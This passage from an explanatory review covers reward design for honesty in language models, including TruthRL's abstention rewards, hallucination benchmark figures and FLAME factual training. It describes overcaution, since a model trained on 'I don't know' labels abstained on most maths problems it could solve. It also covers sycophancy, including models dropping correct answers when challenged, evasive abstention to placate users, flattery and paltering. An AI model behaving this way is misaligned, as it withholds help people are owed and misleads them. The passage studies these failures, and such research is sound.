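In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. An abstention therefore scored above average exactly when the group had more wrong answers than right ones.

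The team also varied the reward for abstaining. When that reward is *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if *p* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model was given retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
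| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The model responded much as the calculation predicts. When abstaining was penalized as heavily as an error, it almost stopped abstaining. A neutral reward for abstaining cut wrong answers from 39.5% to 19.4%, but also reduced right answers by 3.7 percentage points. That trade is worth making if a wrong answer does at least about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

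Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward is best, but they measure success as right answers minus wrong ones, which assumes k is 1. If each error subtracts three points instead, the model trained with the neutral reward scores −1.6 and the one trained with the reward of +0.5 scores 3.1. A developer might well prefer the second, more cautious model for medical questions.

A model trained to be more honest can lose more right answers when it has no documents to consult. Training Qwen2.5 7B with the neutral reward cut its wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9% on average over four sets of questions, but its right answers also fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. On the hardest set, the model lost more than half of its few right answers.

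Supervised training can also teach a model to abstain, but the model may then abstain too often. The team labelled a question "I don't know" if the model had failed it in all 256 attempts. After training on these labels, the Llama model abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems, most of which it could solve before this training. The model trained with the neutral reward abstained on 3% and solved slightly more than before.

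### How often current models invent facts

"Hallucination rate" has several definitions, which produce different figures. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, and measures how often the model answers these wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

High accuracy on this test doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. In June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quoted its hallucination rate as 86%. If both figures describe the same version, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly. The same post lists hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus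 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores are not comparable with these. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on the revised test, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. By the benchmark's definition, this would mean that the model answered no more than 2.3% of all questions wrongly and abstained on most of the others it did not answer correctly. Voss instead describes 4.2% as the rate on factual questions in general. Google had not yet released the model, and the figure is second-hand.

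Other tests count different things. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that the rate of factual errors on OpenAI's internal benchmarks fell from 53.6% to 16.7% with GPT-6.1 Terra. For the easier task of summarising a supplied text, Voss cites July 2026 rates of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these figures isolates the effect of rewarding accuracy or abstention, because the developers changed many other things as well.

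### Answers that a fact check can't judge

*FLAME* first sorts prompts by whether they call for facts, because fact-checking gives a model no useful feedback on something like a bedtime story about a pig that goes to the moon. Applying factual preferences to every prompt reduced the model's false claims from 30.3 to 25.3 per biography, but it also lowered the model's win rate against ordinary DPO from 52% to 47%.

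The team also tried using a sorter to skip sentences that need no checking, such as "Of course." The number of false claims rose from 30.3 to 36.8, apparently because the sorter was unreliable and added noise to the reward.

Checking answers also requires a good source. Tian and colleagues used only people and illnesses with a Wikipedia article, so their results provide little evidence about obscure subjects, where models are most likely to invent things.

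Rewarding accuracy can make answers shorter or vaguer, which is sometimes appropriate. The ordinary DPO model invented many details about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew. After *FLAME* training, the model wrote less about her but still wrote at length about the better-known Ji Sung. Vagueness is harder to justify when the model has the facts, and the labelling instructions for F-DPO discourage it by counting vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. But they also let the judge mark down an honest "I don't know", because it leaves out the critical facts.

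Counting true claims also cannot detect paltering, which is misleading someone without stating anything false. Detecting it would require knowing what the answer should have contained.

### Whether factual training reduces sycophancy

A reward for accuracy ought to discourage a model from endorsing a user's false claim, since the endorsement is itself a false statement. Unlike a penalty on all agreement, it would not discourage the model from agreeing with true claims.

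But the reward can do this only on prompts where a user states a belief. A request for a biography of Yo-Yo Ma doesn't include one, and neither do most factual test questions. A model that learns to check what it knows might also do so when a user objects, but models often abandon answers they know to be right when a user challenges them. Knowing more, or being more cautious about what they don't know, wouldn't necessarily change that.

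Tian, Lin, Chaduvula, Wei and their colleagues report no test of sycophancy in the four main training experiments described here. The nearest evidence comes from questions in *TruthRL* that name the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger. Training cut the share of wrong answers to these questions from 39.8% to 16.5%, mostly because the model answered correctly more often. This suggests that the model became less easily led by an option in the prompt, but the prompts included no sign that the user preferred any particular option.

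Abstaining could also give models a new way to be sycophantic. If a user insists that people use only ten per cent of their brains, a model that replies "I can't say for certain" avoids both the penalty for a false claim and the awkwardness of correcting the user. If abstaining earns a neutral reward, the correction still scores higher, provided that the model is confident enough to give it. But if the developer also rewards users' approval, the evasive answer may score higher.

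Flattery is even harder to catch with a fact check, because much of it makes no factual claim. Nothing in Wikipedia could contradict "What a brilliant hook!" A fact check would penalize the answer that repeats the myth under a bold heading, but not the praise.
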